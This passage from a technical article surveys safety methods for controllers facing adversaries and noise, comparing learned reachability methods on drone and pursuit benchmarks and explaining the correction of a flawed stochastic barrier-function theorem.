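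3. Swap the roles, so that the opponent tries random sequences, and keep the worst result.
4. Train the network to match both results as well as the differential equation.

In 100,000 simulated flights in which a drone had to avoid a pillar in wind, MADR was safe in 98.9%, which leaves about 1,100 unsafe flights. ISAACS, which trains a controller and an opponent against each other by reinforcement learning, was safe in 86.6%.

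Teoh and colleagues also tested a pursuit game small enough to solve on a grid. Two robots drive at the same constant speed, and the evader must stay more than 0.36 metres from the pursuer for three seconds. The capture rates below come from 100 starting states that are only narrowly safe according to the grid solution.

| Evader's policy | Caught by the grid-based pursuer | Caught by the DeepReach pursuer | Share of the test region classed as unsafe |
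|---|---|---|---|
| Grid solution | 10% | 0% | 7.51% |
| MADR | 17% | 1% | 7.82% |
| DeepReach | 71% | 45% | 4.60% |
| ISAACS | 60% | 20% | 0.37% |

An exact evader would never be caught from these states. Even the grid-based evader lost ten times, presumably because of rounding in the grid and the simulation. The choice of pursuer matters as much here as it did for the Go programs. Testing against only the DeepReach pursuer would have made MADR look 99% safe instead of 83%.

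Teoh and colleagues also report overlap with the true solution, which can be misleading too. ISAACS scores 0.928 out of 1 although it finds at most a twentieth of the unsafe region. The figures are consistent with a score computed on the safe region, which covers more than 92% of the test area. On such a score, a method that called every state safe would get about 0.925.

The training covers only three seconds. Teoh and colleagues say the exact solution stops changing at roughly that point. In longer runs with real robots, the grid-based pursuer caught the grid-based evader after 31 seconds on average. Teoh and colleagues leave formal guarantees for the learned networks to future work.

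### Barrier functions with a learned opponent

A shield for a continuous system can use V to decide when to intervene. A last-minute filter, like the one in *GUARDIAN*, does so only when the worst possible next state would have a negative value. A *control barrier function* intervenes earlier by limiting how fast the margin may shrink. In discrete time, it is a function h that is non-negative only at safe states, and the controller must choose an input for which

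the worst next value of h is at least β(h(x)).

For example, with β(h) = 0.9h, a margin of 10 centimetres may fall no lower than 9 centimetres in one step. The filter picks the permitted input closest to the one the task policy proposed.

Oh and colleagues prove that the exact V is a barrier function for the whole maximal set, for any strictly increasing β with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r. By the Isaacs equation, the controller always has an input that keeps the next value of V at or above V(x) in the worst case, and this input satisfies the barrier condition. Any input that satisfies this condition keeps V non-negative, so the same argument applies at the next step.

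Their program replaces V with a network and the minimum over disturbances with a second network that predicts the worst push. They train this second network against many saved versions of the controller. They prove only a local result for the resulting filter. If the predicted push is at least as bad as those from all slightly altered versions of the network, the filter's condition also holds for those versions. A very different push could still violate the condition.

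Oh and colleagues tested both filters on a simulated four-legged robot that an opponent could push with up to 50 newtons. A trial failed if a corner of the robot's torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 100% with the barrier filter, 38% with the last-minute filter and 16% with no filter. With the exact V, both filters would be safe. Oh and colleagues attribute the last-minute filter's failures to errors in the learned V, which matter more when the filter acts only at the edge of the safe set.

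Fifty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. The test opponent was also the network that the barrier filter uses to predict pushes, so the filter had an accurate model of its attacker. A newly trained opponent would be a harder test, as it was for the patched versions of KataGo.

### Conditions that the opponent fixes at the start

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) studies an opponent who chooses only the starting conditions, such as the weather and a car's initial speed. After that, the system is deterministic.

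If the opponent may choose a snowstorm in which no driver could avoid a crash, every policy has the same worst case, so training against that worst case does not improve the policy. The method therefore searches for the largest set of conditions under which safety is possible while it trains a policy for them. One safe run proves that a condition is solvable, at least for the length of that run, but an unsafe run does not prove that it is unsolvable, because a better policy might have succeeded.

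Training combines ordinary samples with *exploration* samples, which come from conditions that the program currently classifies as unsolvable, and *rehearsal* samples, which come from solvable conditions where the current policy does badly. In one task, a hopping robot had to recover at a narrow gap between two platforms. Once the other conditions were solved, about a third of the samples went to the gap, and the robot eventually learned to stay safe there.

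On difficult starting conditions, the policies covered over 50% more cases than the best earlier method. The researchers count a condition as solvable only if at least one of the tested methods solved it, so the safety rates leave out any condition that could be solved but that none of those methods solved. They also say that the convergence guarantees behind the method may not hold for their program, because it only approximates the worst condition.

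The policy in their formulation receives the conditions as an input, so it can brake earlier when the road is icy. Ensuring safety without this information is harder, as in the example of the robot that didn't see the lamp.

### Barrier functions for continuous noise

In continuous time, the standard model of random disturbance is *Brownian motion*, a continuous random path W. Its change over a period of length t is Gaussian with mean zero and variance t. Suppose h is the robot's distance from the edge of the safe region and changes according to

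dh = μ dt + σ dW.

Here μ, the *drift*, is the average rate of change, which the controller can influence, and σ is the strength of the noise.

Without noise, requiring μ ≥ −h is enough for safety, because the distance h then never falls below h(0)e⁻ᵗ, which is always positive. Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, applied the same condition to the drift of a noisy system and stated a theorem that the system stays safe forever with probability one.

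Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, pointed out that this theorem contradicted an earlier result and gave an example in which the system can leave the safe set. Clark himself helped correct the theorem the following year. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) uses standard Brownian motion W as a counterexample. With h = W and no control, the drift is zero, which is at least −h whenever h is positive, so the condition holds. But a Brownian path that starts at 1 reaches zero within one unit of time with probability 0.32, within 100 units with probability 0.92, and eventually with probability one.

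The condition fails because it limits only the average movement. Over a short time t, drift moves the system in proportion to t, while noise typically moves it in proportion to √t. In a ten-thousandth of a second, a drift of 1 moves h by 0.0001, and noise of strength 1 typically moves it by 0.01. Near the edge, an ordinary drift is therefore too weak to offset the noise.

The proof went wrong in an induction over time. It divided time at the moments when h crossed a level θ, then showed that a certain bound held on each interval in turn. This covers all time only if the crossing times grow without limit. But a Brownian path that reaches θ immediately crosses it infinitely often, so all the later crossing times coincide with the first. The intervals between them have length zero, and the induction never gets past that moment. Five later papers that So and colleagues cite had used the theorem's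 guarantee.

### What the repaired condition demands

The repair uses B = 1/h, which becomes infinite at the edge. If the drift of B stays bounded near the edge, B remains finite with probability one and h never reaches zero. The original proof of this result used the same kind of induction, so So and colleagues gave a new one. By the rules of stochastic calculus, the drift of B is −μ/h² + σ²/h³. Requiring this to be at most α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, gives the corrected condition:

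μ − σ²/h ≥ −h² α(h).

The new term σ²/h grows without limit as the robot approaches the edge, while the allowance on the right shrinks to zero. For σ = 0.1 m/√s, the robot must move away from the edge at an average speed of about 0.1 m/s when it is 10 cm away, 1 m/s at 1 cm and 10 m/s at 1 mm. Nishimura and Hoshino's condition leads to the same σ²/h term in their example.

An unlimited push isn't enough by itself, because it must also grow fast enough. So and colleagues analyse drifts of the form μ = γσ²/hᵖ. For constant noise and positive γ, the cases are:

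| Drift near the edge | Does the system reach the edge? |
|---|---|
| p < 1 | yes, with positive probability |
| p = 1 and γ < ½ | yes, with positive probability |
| p = 1 and γ ≥ ½ | no, with probability one |
| p > 1 | no, with probability one |

A drift of 1/√h, for example, is unbounded but too weak. The corrected condition requires γ of about 1 near the edge, twice the minimum, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A system that never reaches the edge may still come arbitrarily close to it, as happens at γ = ½. A designer who needs a physical gap has to include it in the definition of h.

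The same condition can protect against an opponent who adds a bounded push to the drift. If the controller satisfies it for the worst push at every moment, the guarantee holds against every opponent policy, because the argument relies only on a bound on the drift of B. Very close to the edge, the opponent's push is small compared with σ²/h, so the noise is harder to handle than the opponent.

### Real motors have limits

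No motor can supply an unlimited push. If the noise doesn't fade near the edge, a bounded push leaves a positive probability of crossing it. For a robot that always moves away at average speed U, the probability of ever reaching the edge from distance h is

exp(−2Uh/σ²).

With U = 1 m/s and σ = 0.1, a robot that starts 10 centimetres from the bad set has about a two in a billion chance of ever reaching it, provided the robot keeps moving away forever.

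Nishimura and Hoshino use a similar formula for a controller that pushes at full strength only in a narrow strip beside the edge. In their example, with the same U and σ, the strip is about one centimetre wide. They conclude that a system starting outside the strip stays safe forever with probability at least 0.862.

The calculation supports a weaker claim, a bound on the probability that a system already in the strip reaches the edge before leaving the strip. The system can come back, and in the simulation another command keeps driving it towards the edge. It returns repeatedly, with a positive chance of crossing each time, so it eventually crosses with probability one. The lane robot with Gaussian errors fails for the same reason.

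Almost-sure safety with a bounded push is possible if the noise fades quickly enough near the edge. For instance, if σ is proportional to h, then so is σ²/h, and the required push shrinks to zero at the edge. Some disturbances might weaken this way, but a designer can't assume that wind or wheel slip will.

Digital controllers are also limited because they update their commands only at intervals. The drones in Teoh and colleagues' experiments received 50 commands per second. Between commands, the push can't respond to the noise, and Brownian motion has a positive probability of covering any distance in a fiftieth of a second. So if the noise stays equally strong up to the edge, such a controller can't be almost surely safe, even with a motor of unlimited strength.
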